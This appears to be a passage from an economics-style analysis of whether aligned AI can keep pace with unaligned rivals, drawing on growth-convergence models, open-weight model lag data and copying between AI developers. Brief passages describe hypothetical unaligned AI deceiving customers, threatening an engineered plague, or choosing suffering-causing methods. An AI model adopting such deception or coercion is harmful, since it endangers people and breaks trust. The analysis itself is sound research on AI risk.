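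This dispute does little to settle whether a gap can compound. An equation with country fixed effects and one convergence speed for all countries makes them all grow at the same rate in the long run, so a permanent handicap can lower a country's income level but not its long-run growth. Acemoglu and Molina's estimate for democracy comes from an equation of this form, in which a permanent transition raises income per person by about 20% after 25 years. Measuring an alignment tax with such an equation would show a fixed gap even if the tax compounded, because the equation allows no other result.

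### Catching up without copying

Poor countries can also catch up by building roads, machines and factories of kinds they already use, and nothing in that process involves learning from a leader. A country with little capital per worker gets a lot of extra output from the next machine, so it grows fast until the returns diminish. In the standard growth model, this alone gives a speed of

λ = (1 − α)(n + g + d),

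where α is capital's share of income, n the growth of the workforce, g the growth of technology and d the rate at which capital wears out. With n + g + d at 6% a year and α at one-third, λ is 4%. Mankiw, Romer and Weil counted schooling as a second kind of capital, which raised the combined share to two-thirds and lowered λ to 2%. Their model assumes that technology improves equally fast everywhere. So the whole of the "iron law" could arise in a world where nobody copies anything, with c at zero.

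Growth accounting, which splits growth into the contributions of capital, labour and productivity, also suggests that copying plays a limited role. When capital's share of income is allowed to differ between countries, physical and human capital explain most of the convergence since 1980, and productivity explains the smaller part.

Copying probably matters more in manufacturing. Rodrik (2011), in *Unconditional Convergence*, found that output per worker in manufacturing industries converges without any controls, at roughly 3% a year. Whole economies did not converge in the same way because manufacturing employs few people in the poorest countries. Factories that sell on world markets face foreign competition and can buy foreign machines and designs, so they have reason and opportunity to copy. However, output per worker also depends on capital per worker, and his data cover only formal firms,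 which are the most able to learn from abroad.

Suppose, generously, that copying explained all of the convergence that a regression picks up. The speed would still not equal c, because the growth gap affects it too. Close to its long-run position, a laggard returns at the rate c + δ in the Nelson-Phelps model, at c in the intermediate Gompertz model, and at c − δ in the logistic. With a growth gap of one point a year, three observed speeds would imply these copying speeds and long-run technology ratios:

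| Speed of convergence | Nelson-Phelps | Gompertz | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | c = 0.5%, B = 0.33 | c = 1.5%, B = 0.51 | c = 2.5%, B = 0.60 |
| 2% | c = 1%, B = 0.50 | c = 2%, B = 0.61 | c = 3%, B = 0.67 |
| 4% | c = 3%, B = 0.75 | c = 4%, B = 0.78 | c = 5%, B = 0.80 |

The logistic laggard ends up ahead only because it needs a higher c to catch up at the same speed. These figures are upper limits, because capital may account for some of that speed. If capital accounts for half of a 2% speed, the Nelson-Phelps laggard does no copying, and its technology ratio would go to zero.

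### Measuring the copying speed directly

A better estimate of c starts from productivity and leaves capital out. Benhabib and Spiegel measured the technology of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 by taking each country's output and subtracting what its capital and labour should have produced. They then related the growth of technology to average years of schooling, both alone and in combination with the country's technological distance from the United States. They also estimated the parameter s, which is −1 for the Nelson-Phelps form and 1 for the logistic.

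With schooling as of 1960, the estimate of s was 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether the equation had a constant term. With average schooling over the period, it was about 1.2 in both cases. All four estimates are more than two standard errors above −1, the Nelson-Phelps value, which is fairly clear evidence against that model. They are only 1.4 to 1.7 standard errors above zero, the Gompertz case, in which help from copying keeps rising with distance from the leader and the laggard's relative productivity never falls below some minimum. The evidence that help from copying stops rising at large distances is therefore weaker than the evidence that it rises less than proportionally.

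In their logistic version with average schooling, the copying speed equals 0.0135 times the natural logarithm of years of schooling. A country that averages two years of schooling copies at 0.9% a year, one that averages five years at 2.2%, and one that averages ten years at 3.1%. The statistical uncertainty on the 2.2% estimate runs from about 1.2% to 3.2%. A laggard copying at 2.2% a year would settle at 0.54 of the leader's productivity if its growth gap were one percentage point and at 0.08 if the gap were two points. If the gap were above 2.2 points, it would fall behind without limit.

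Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated how many years of schooling a country needed in 1960 to match American productivity growth. Their preferred estimate was 1.78 years, though other versions of the equation gave estimates from 1.29 to 2.75. Of the 27 countries below 1.78 years, 22 fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. The summary of their 2005 chapter gives the same count.

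They estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that it appears to predict, and they said themselves that this was no formal test. The comparison with the other countries is also weaker than they claimed in their 2002 draft. They wrote that 49 of the 84 countries outgrew the United States, but by the growth rates they list for each country, only 32 did and 51 did not. By those rates, 81% of the countries below the schooling threshold fell behind, against 52% of those above it.

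Their measure of technology is also rough. Productivity fell in ten of the countries, including by 1.5% a year in Mozambique and 0.2% a year in Venezuela. In both models a laggard's technology can only improve, since inventing and copying both add to it. Measured productivity must therefore also reflect war, misrule and swings in the oil price, which tend to hit countries with little schooling.

By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years of schooling. The model implied that nearly every country would start gaining on the United States in productivity. Kremer and colleagues found that incomes did start to catch up from the late 1990s, which fits this prediction and comes from years outside Benhabib and Spiegel's data. But they measured income rather than productivity, and the convergence was slow. They also looked for an income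 threshold that more and more countries had crossed, and found no sign of one.

### Earlier arrival, thinner use

Both kinds of regression treat technology as a single number. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri instead looked at 25 technologies invented over the past 200 years, from mechanical spindles to the internet, in 132 countries. Comin's *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (2014) separates the delay before a technology reaches a country from how much the country uses it once it has fully spread. On a graph of use over time, a later arrival moves a country's curve to the right and less use moves it down. The estimate of use accounts for richer people buying more of everything.

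New technologies now reach poorer countries with much shorter delays. Steamships and spindles reached them long after richer countries, while mobile phones and the internet reached both within a few years. But the gap in how much countries use these technologies has grown. The median non-Western country eventually used spindles and steamships about as much as Western countries did, whereas it uses the internet only about a third as much.

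Comin and Mestieri then put these patterns into a growth model. Western countries' productivity grew 0.85 points a year faster than other countries' over two centuries, and differences in diffusion reproduced 0.75 points of that. Late arrival of technologies caused most of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and thin use of them caused most of it in the twentieth. Comin's explanation is that using one technology teaches people to use its successors, so early adopters find more uses for whatever comes next. He concludes that countries rarely skip a generation of technology, as some did when they went straight to mobile phones.

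A country can therefore get new methods soon after the leader and still be much less productive. Suppose a new method doubles output per worker and reaches leader and laggard on the same day. If the leader applies it to 90% of its work and the laggard to 30%, the leader's productivity is 1.9 times that of the old method and the laggard's is 1.3 times, a ratio of 0.68. Estimating c from arrival dates would show no gap.

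Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, reach a similar view by studying invention. They used language models to extract 54,079 innovations, with dates and places, from Wikipedia. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries at a time, with less than a tenth of the world's people, produced half of these innovations. Canada, Australia, Austria and Spain have always had few innovations per person but are prosperous, and other countries' growth tends to rise after the leading country innovates more. Copying can evidently support a high standard of living with little invention at home. In their model of 63 countries since 1500, barriers to adopting foreign ideas explain nearly nine-tenths of the differences in output per person by 1900. Barriers that keep a country's researchers from building on foreign ideas tend to be higher still,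 so a lagging country may find it easier to use the leader's innovations than to learn to produce new ones.

### From countries to AI systems

The copying speed of about 2% a year shouldn't be applied to AI. Much of what slows copying in a country takes a long time to change, since a population needs decades to raise its average schooling. An AI developer can read a paper in an afternoon and test the method within weeks, so its copying speed could be many times higher. The growth gap that copying has to offset could also be many times higher. The comparison between copying speed and the growth gap still applies. American productivity grew at 1.5% a year in Benhabib and Spiegel's data, so a middling country's copying speed was roughly one and a half times the leader's entire growth rate. Such a country could have a growth gap of half a point without falling far behind. If the gap had been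 as large as the leader's whole growth rate, the country would have ended up at about 0.3 of the leader's productivity.

Countries also give little evidence about lasting growth gaps. Kremer and colleagues note that a country's growth in one decade hardly predicts its growth in the next. A government that chooses badly may be replaced by one that chooses well, and the leader's growth may slow, as Britain's did relative to the United States. An alignment tax on growth could be much more persistent, because the aligned side would grow more slowly for as long as it kept its limits. The closest parallel is countries with very little schooling, most of which fell behind until their schooling improved.

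The other difficulty is that the laggards that caught up after 1990 were also adopting the leaders' policies and institutions, but an aligned AI can't adopt the one feature that separates it from an unaligned rival. Conditional convergence is therefore the better guide, since it holds the laggard's handicaps fixed. It suggests that the gap in level will persist, and that the 2% speed is how quickly the laggard approaches its own long-run level, however low that is.

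Comin's distinction between a technology's arrival and its use probably transfers best, because it doesn't depend on how long anything takes. Two developers may get the same technique in the same month, but the aligned one may apply it to fewer tasks, or more slowly, because people have to check the results. Comparing release dates would then overstate how well the aligned developer is keeping up. The more useful measure is the share of work each side does with the new method.

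## Estimating the speed of catch-up from firms and AI developers

Firms are a closer parallel to competing AI developers than countries are. Two companies in the same industry can hire from the same universities, buy from the same suppliers and rely on the same courts, so differences in schooling and government explain little about why one stays behind the other. Economists have also measured how much copying costs a firm.

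### Copying between firms

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared what inventors spent, and how long they took, to develop 48 new products at American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies with what a rival needed, or would have needed, to bring out a similar product. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. But in roughly half the cases the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90%, and in about one case in seven copying cost at least as much as inventing, usually because the inventor had know-how from related products that rivals could not learn from patents or samples. Patents raised the typical cost of imitation by only 11%, and rivals copied about 60% of the patented products within four years.

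These figures are evidence on whether copying has a minimum cost, which determines whether a follower keeps up in the simplified Barro and Sala-i-Martin model. If the leader grows at 3% a year, a laggard whose research budget would produce 2% growth through invention falls behind. If it spends the whole budget on copying instead, at 65% of the cost of inventing, it grows at 2%/0.65, or 3.1%, and barely keeps pace. If its budget would produce only 1.5% growth through invention, copying raises that to 2.3%, and it still falls further behind unless copying gets cheaper as the gap widens. Mansfield's firms were established competitors, so his averages are a poor guide to the cost of copying for a laggard far behind.

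More recent evidence on firms is less encouraging. The OECD paper *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016) compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year among the leading firms and 0.6% among the rest. In services the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. At those rates, the other firms' productivity relative to the leaders falls by 23% in manufacturing and 31% in services over twelve years. Andrews and colleagues also found that being far behind raised a firm's growth by less than it used to.

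The 2.2-point difference in manufacturing understates the growth gap δ, because laggard firms were already copying whatever they could. The measurement is also imperfect, because the leading 5% are not the same firms every year and a firm that can charge high prices looks more productive than it is. Andrews and colleagues corrected for pricing power and still found divergence, though such corrections are rough.

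Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates (2023), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, looked for the cause of the decline in dynamism using a model in which two firms compete in each industry. The lagging firm can advance through its own inventions, and sometimes it can copy the leader's technology outright. Akcigit and Ates fitted the model to American data and let taxes, research subsidies, the chance of copying and other factors change over time. A fall in the chance of copying best explained why industries had become more concentrated, profits had risen and fewer new firms had appeared. In the model, less copying also leads firms that are far behind to invest less, because their next invention would gain them little. A laggard that loses access to the leader's methods may therefore also grow more slowly through its own inventions, which widens δ. The evidence is indirect, since Akcigit and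 Ates inferred the change in copying mainly from its effects.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers can compare two groups of AI developers. Some publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Others keep the weights private and sell access. The best models have usually had private weights, so open-weight developers have usually been the ones catching up. They can copy any method they can see, so their record of catching up is closer to a best case for aligned AI than to a forecast.

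Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model on a given date and finding how long ago closed models reached the same score. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with Meta's Llama-3-405B. OpenAI later released o1-preview, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open equivalent, DeepSeek-R1, only four months after that.

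Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, they measured how far back they had to go to find a leading closed model that was not clearly better than that day's best open one. This test was generous, because the open model only had to win at least 5% of simulated comparisons. When they required it to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Their earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

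The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warned that the lag did not predict whether open developers would match the unusually large advances two closed models made in April.

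The open models came later, but they were not expensive. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while the older closed model that matched it on short tasks cost $15.17. An aligned AI could likewise arrive later than a rival and still cost less.

Later measurements show no clear trend. Epoch's Alexander Barry put Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

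In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December, the day Raschka's figures later appeared. He didn't believe it, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat over time, at just under five months.

Most of these estimates of the lag are probably too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. They also note that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly bet that a leading index was misrepresenting the true frontier. AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

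Also, "the best open-weight model" is the best of many developers' models. When one developer falls behind, another takes its place in the comparison, so the group's lag is shorter than a typical member's. On AISI's simulated network attack, for example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it came out. If only one or two developers were building aligned AI, their lag could be much longer than the group's.

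### What a steady lag says about B and c

A lag in time can be turned into the technology ratio B. If the leader's productivity grows steadily at a rate G, a laggard that is τ years behind has

B = exp(−Gτ).

The result depends heavily on how fast the leader is improving:

| Leader's productivity grows by | B with a 4-month lag | B with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| a factor of 2 a year | 0.79 | 0.67 |
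| a factor of 10 a year | 0.46 | 0.26 |

No one knows which row describes AI, because a point on a capability index is not a unit of productivity. Scores and lags can also give different impressions of how far behind a developer is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of benchmarks. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the leading closed model had reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is the age of the score GLM-5.2 matched, so it doesn't show how long its developer will need to reach 60.

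Even a precise estimate of B is not enough to work out the copying speed c. Suppose B has been steady at 0.8. In the Nelson-Phelps model, a steady B equals c/(c + δ), so we know only that c is four times δ. The laggard might be copying at 4% a year and offsetting a growth gap of one percentage point, or copying at 400% a year and offsetting a gap of 100 points. It might also be copying nothing, if it started late and has improved at the leader's pace ever since. In that case, c and δ are both zero.

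These laggards look the same until something stops the copying. B then falls by about 1% a year in the first case, falls from 0.8 to 0.29 in a single year in the second, and stays at 0.8 in the third. A four-month lag that holds for years is therefore weak evidence that a laggard could cope without access to its leader.

Measuring c would require observing how fast the laggard recovers after the leader jumps ahead. Suppose the extra distance shrinks at a rate r. As for countries, this recovery rate equals c + δ in the Nelson-Phelps model, which gives c = rB, and c − δ in the logistic model, which gives c = r/B.

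The research firm SemiAnalysis describes jumps of this kind. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and argues that each began when one laboratory moved ahead, after which others worked out what it had done and closed the gap. If laggards close half of the extra distance in four months, r is about 2.1 a year. With B at 0.8, the copying speed c would be about 1.7 (170%) a year in the Nelson-Phelps model and 2.6 (260%) in the logistic model, roughly a hundred times the 2% a year of a middling country.

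The implied growth gap is also very large, at 40 to 50 points a year, so the faster copying would leave the laggard no better off than a slow copier with a small growth gap. This calculation is only illustrative, because the four months and the 0.8 are both assumptions. Estimates of c from real recoveries would also be too high if a leader's jump prompted laggards to spend more on their own research.

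### Catch-up algorithmic progress

Catch-up algorithmic progress is another measure of how quickly laggards can follow. It is the yearly fall in the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) needed to match a capability that some model already has. If a capability took 100 units of compute last year and takes 10 today, catch-up progress was tenfold.

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress was about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, but it covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress between 2023 and 2025. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

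MIRI's post estimates the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score from 5 upwards in steps of 5, it lists the models that reach the score in order of release, keeps only those that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list, and fits a straight line through the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall for that score. A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of about 60 times a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The median is 16 times. Taking other research into account, the post estimates a fall of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

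One commenter on the post objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Including such models makes later ones look like great advances. The post's author recalculated without them and got 44 and 16 times. The commenter then withdrew the claim, though he still thought the drop from about 60 was large for removing two models. His broader complaint holds up better, because the method gave results from 1.15 to more than 19,000 times a year when he used different scores and different rules for which compute estimates to trust. Including Grok 4 produced results in the billions.

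The critic also gave two reasons the estimate was probably too high. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training. Many also reason at length before they answer, so they need less compute in training but more each time someone uses them.

The author and the critic disagreed less than this suggests. Both forecast how much training compute it would take by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. The author expected a twentyfold fall and the critic about a thirteenfold one. It is hard to say who was closer because Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, and by November 2026 the leading closed model scored 65.

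A newsletter from Epoch AI reviews the published estimates, whose central values run from 3 to about 20 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It criticises fitting lines through only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which by this method implies progress of 5¹² times a year. The problem with more elaborate statistical models is that they assume every developer has equally good methods at any one time. Allowing for differences between developers could make progress up to nine times slower than one of the estimates.

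Tenfold progress every year is also hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs and came out nearly six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. The newsletter attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text written by stronger models. Counts of training compute usually leave out the compute used to build the stronger model, so part of the laggard's apparent efficiency comes from compute the leader used.

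Catch-up progress is therefore different from c, because it combines copying with everybody's new discoveries and also reduces the compute the leader needs. Even so, a laggard with a fixed compute budget reaches the leader's current capability after log(k)/log(m) years, where k is how many times more compute the leader used and m is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

| Compute needed falls each year by | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute | Delay if alignment doubles the compute needed |
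|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 4 months |
| 20 times | 9 months | 3 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2 months |

An alignment tax that always doubled the compute needed would thus delay aligned AI by a few months, and the delay wouldn't grow. This holds only if aligned AI can use all the savings assumed in the table. If the tax rose with each generation, the delay would lengthen.

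### How methods travel between AI developers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute could keep up by copying. In 2025, the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The essay points out that copying narrows a gap only when it helps the laggard more than the leader, since a tenfold difference remains tenfold if both adopt the same trick.

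Developers can rebuild a rival's advance from papers, from product behaviour or just from knowing that it is possible. Academics came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. They knew its broad design but few details, and their system scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months.

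The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months. Epoch estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If that pace continued, the tenfold reduction in four months would become a thousandfold reduction in a year, which is a reason not to infer a rate of progress from one pair of models. Open publication also helps the leading developers, who read the same papers and can study the open-weight models.

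Researchers who change employers take know-how with them, including know-how of the kind that made some of the products Mansfield studied so costly to imitate. Some move from richer laboratories to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but higher pay draws many the other way. Epoch estimates that junior research salaries are around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. These moves may well add more to the leaders' growth than to the laggards'.

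**Training on a rival's outputs.** A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers. The industry calls this distillation, though the word originally meant training on the stronger model's full set of probabilities for each next word. Epoch thinks this is the most helpful channel for laggards because it could cut the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Training a model on another model's outputs can take little data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and alleged at least 10 million exchanges in MiniMax's case. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens. Google has also complained, and according to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly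 sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning behind its answers.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that several leading Chinese laboratories accused of distillation deny that it explains their progress. The companies they are catching up with have a commercial interest in saying that it does. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released a model that greatly narrowed the gap, the White House stepped up its own allegations and hinted at sanctions.

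Distillation passes on some abilities better than others. The smallest of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A laggard could therefore match the leader on a few measured skills while staying well behind on broad knowledge, and a benchmark of those skills would show almost no lag. Training on a model's answers can also pass on its unwanted traits, which matters more for aligned AI than for an ordinary competitor.

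**Released weights.** Downloading a model's weights copies all its capabilities at once, with no need to understand how it works. Laggards usually publish weights more than leaders do, so this channel mostly passes capabilities in the wrong direction to close a gap. Leaders can also delay releasing their weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights has grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. An unaligned AI that wanted influence would have little reason to release its weights.

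### Computing power and shared suppliers

A laggard may know exactly what its leader did and still be unable to use that knowledge. AI developers need compute to use what they learn, much as Nelson and Phelps's farmers needed schooling, so compute is part of their absorptive capacity.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a great deal of compute. His team added three improvements that work at any scale to a language model with only 165 million parameters, and together these matched the effect of about 3.5 times more compute. Advances that need large scale, above all the transformer (the design behind today's language models), have had the effect of multiplying compute by 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough compute. Josephson estimates that they account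 for perhaps 99% of all historical gains. The exact share is uncertain because his experiments used a small model and he classified the large-scale advances mainly from the literature.

If he is roughly right, publishing a method does not close the gap between rich and poor developers, and may widen it. According to Epoch's essay, MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the experiments needed to find out what works. Even a laggard that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

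Aligned AI might not be short of compute. In Christiano's scenario, humans and their AI own 99% of resources, so they would have far more compute than their rival even while lagging in technology. Copying could then let them catch up much faster than compute-poor open-weight developers have.

Shared suppliers can make copying look stronger than it is. Most AI developers depend on the same few chipmakers, and many buy training data from the same companies, such as Surge AI and Scale AI. When a supplier sells everyone a faster chip or a better dataset, all its customers improve together and the lag between them stays steady, even though none of them has learned from a rival. In the equations, this raises the laggard's own growth and leaves c unchanged.

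In principle, one could separate the effect of suppliers from that of copying by watching what happens when laggards lose one of them. Something like this began in late 2026, when, according to Tom's Hardware, the US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu AI reportedly delayed releases as a result. The article suggests that the lag of Chinese models, currently three to six months, could grow to as much as nine.

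But in the same months, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and other leading developers were hiding more of their models' reasoning. Laggards were losing compute and access to outputs at the same time, so if their lag grew, we could not tell which loss had caused it. We could learn much more about c from a developer that kept its chips but lost access to its rivals' outputs, or the other way round.

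## What an aligned AI can copy while keeping its constraints

An aligned AI may copy an unaligned leader's technology very fast, but unlike open-weight developers, who can adopt any method they manage to work out, it can't use methods that would break the limits that make it aligned.

### Sorting the leader's methods

An aligned AI can use many of its rival's methods without changing them. A cheaper way to cool chips or a faster training algorithm works equally well whoever owns the computers, and Christiano thought the same was true of most plans for gathering resources.

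An aligned AI can copy other methods only with changes that use extra resources. If an unaligned AI runs thousands of software agents unsupervised, an aligned AI can run the same agents, but it must also supervise them. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

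The constraints rule out some methods, such as deceiving people, coercing them, or removing the human checks that slow an AI down. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI that cares only about paperclips threatens to release an engineered plague. In another, a group with 1% of the influence threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of it. An aligned AI couldn't copy these threats even if it dropped its scruples, because it cares about what it would be destroying. The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested that an unaligned AI might choose methods that cause suffering so that rivals with scruples could not follow. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

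Real methods usually mix parts that an aligned AI can copy with parts that it can't. An unaligned AI might outsell its rivals because it analyses customers well and also lies to them. The aligned AI can copy the analysis, so it loses only the extra sales that come from lying. It can also study the lies, because its constraints apply to its actions, not its knowledge, and knowing how a fraud works helps it protect people from one.

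### Technology that suits someone else

A lagging country can see a method and still gain little from it. Economists call such a method inappropriate technology because it suits the conditions of the country that developed it and works less well, or not at all, elsewhere. In the model of Basu and Weil (1998), as Acemoglu and colleagues summarise it, leading countries develop methods that need more equipment per worker than would be ideal for a poor country, which slows the poor country's productivity growth. In Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001), the mismatch is in skills. Rich countries design technologies around their many skilled workers, and a country with few such workers gets less out of them. Output per worker can then differ widely even if every country has free access to every method.

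In *Inappropriate Technologies*, Zilibotti (2022) found that this mismatch mattered more than barriers that keep technology out of a country, though the barriers also mattered, especially for the poorest countries.

The most direct measurements come from farming. Much modern crop research aims at resistance to particular pests and diseases, and researchers can record which countries each one is found in. According to *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, about half of all private investment in agricultural research takes place in the United States. Moscona (2023) counted patents worldwide that concern a particular crop pest or disease. Pests and diseases present in the United States had 57 patents each on average, compared with 11 for those absent from it. The bias toward the United States is stronger among pests found in only one country, with 42 patents each if that country was the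 United States, 1.9 if it was India and 1.0 if it was Brazil.

*Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) combined such data with records of plant varieties and farm output. Countries whose pests differ from those of the leading markets received fewer new varieties and produced less. Moscona and Sastry estimate that inappropriate technology explains 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. For a country with a tenth of the leader's farm productivity, removing the mismatch would raise productivity to only about 14–16% of the leader's level, if the estimate applies to the logarithm of the gap, which is only one way to read it.

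The parallel with AI breaks down because the people who build an aligned AI choose its limits and could drop them, whereas a farmer in India did not choose the local pests. The farmer would lose nothing if the pests disappeared, but an AI that dropped its limits to catch up would no longer be aligned.

Countries can also reduce their mismatch by training more skilled workers or breeding their own seeds, but an aligned AI's mismatch lasts as long as its constraints do. American seed companies ignore foreign pests because foreign farmers bring in less money, not because they want their seeds to fail abroad. An unaligned AI competing with an aligned one, however, might well prefer methods that its rival must refuse.

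In the Acemoglu model, unsuitable technology lowers a country's long-run position, but the country still grows as fast as the frontier. That result assumes the mismatch stays equally severe. Whether an aligned AI would also grow as fast as the frontier depends on how much productivity it loses to its constraints and how that loss changes over time.

### When the gap stays fixed and when it compounds

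Suppose that the aligned AI copies every permitted method perfectly and at once. Any gap that remains then comes from the constraints alone.

**A fixed overhead.** If the aligned AI needs a fraction h more resources than its rival for the same work, then

B = 1/(1 + h).

With h at 25%, B stays at 0.8 even after five centuries, because both sides grow at the same rate. This holds only if the overhead doesn't accumulate. When a new model replaces an old one, the old monitor usually goes too, so the overhead after ten generations is still 25%. If each generation instead adds a 25% check on top of the earlier ones, the aligned AI needs 9.3 times its rival's resources after ten generations, and B falls to 0.11.

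The overhead may also lower the copying speed c, if developers have to redesign each method before they can use it. If redesign makes copying 25% more expensive and the budget stays the same, a copying speed of 4% falls to 3.2%. With a growth gap of one point, the Nelson-Phelps laggard then settles at 0.76 instead of 0.80. In the logistic model, which caps how much copying can add to growth, the same overhead can make a slow copier fall behind permanently. A laggard with c at 1.2% would settle at 0.17 without the overhead, but the overhead cuts c to 0.96%, which is less than the growth gap.

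**Excluded methods that add to output.** Let U be what the leader produces with methods that both sides can use, and X what it produces with methods that the constraints exclude. If the two simply add up, then

B = U/(U + X) = 1/(1 + X/U).

If a company runs an honest business and a fraud that brings in a quarter as much, B is 0.8. As long as the fraud grows no faster than the business, X/U doesn't rise and B doesn't fall. Fraud probably won't grow faster, because it takes a share of what other people produce and cannot outgrow their production for long. If an excluded method instead grew one percentage point a year faster than everything else, B would fall from 0.8 to 0.60 after a century and to 0.03 after five centuries.

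**Excluded methods that multiply output.** Some methods make everything else more productive. The leader's output is then U × M, where M is the factor by which the excluded methods raise it, and B = 1/M. If M stays at 1.25, B stays at 0.8. But if the excluded methods keep improving, so that M grows at a rate m, then

B(t) = B(0) · exp(−mt).

If m is half a percentage point a year, the ratio halves about every 139 years (ln 2 / 0.005). If the two sides start level, the ratio falls to 0.61 after 100 years and 0.08 after 500.

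Faster copying can't help here, because copying closes gaps in U and in this example the two sides have the same U. An analyst who missed this might treat the half point as an ordinary growth gap, put it into the Nelson-Phelps formula with a copying speed of 4%, and conclude that the laggard would settle at 0.89. After 500 years, that forecast would be too high by a factor of eleven.

| What the constraints cost | B at the start | After 100 years | After 500 years |
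|---|---|---|---|
| 25% more resources for the same work | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Excluded methods add a quarter and grow as fast as the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Excluded methods add a quarter and grow one point a year faster | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
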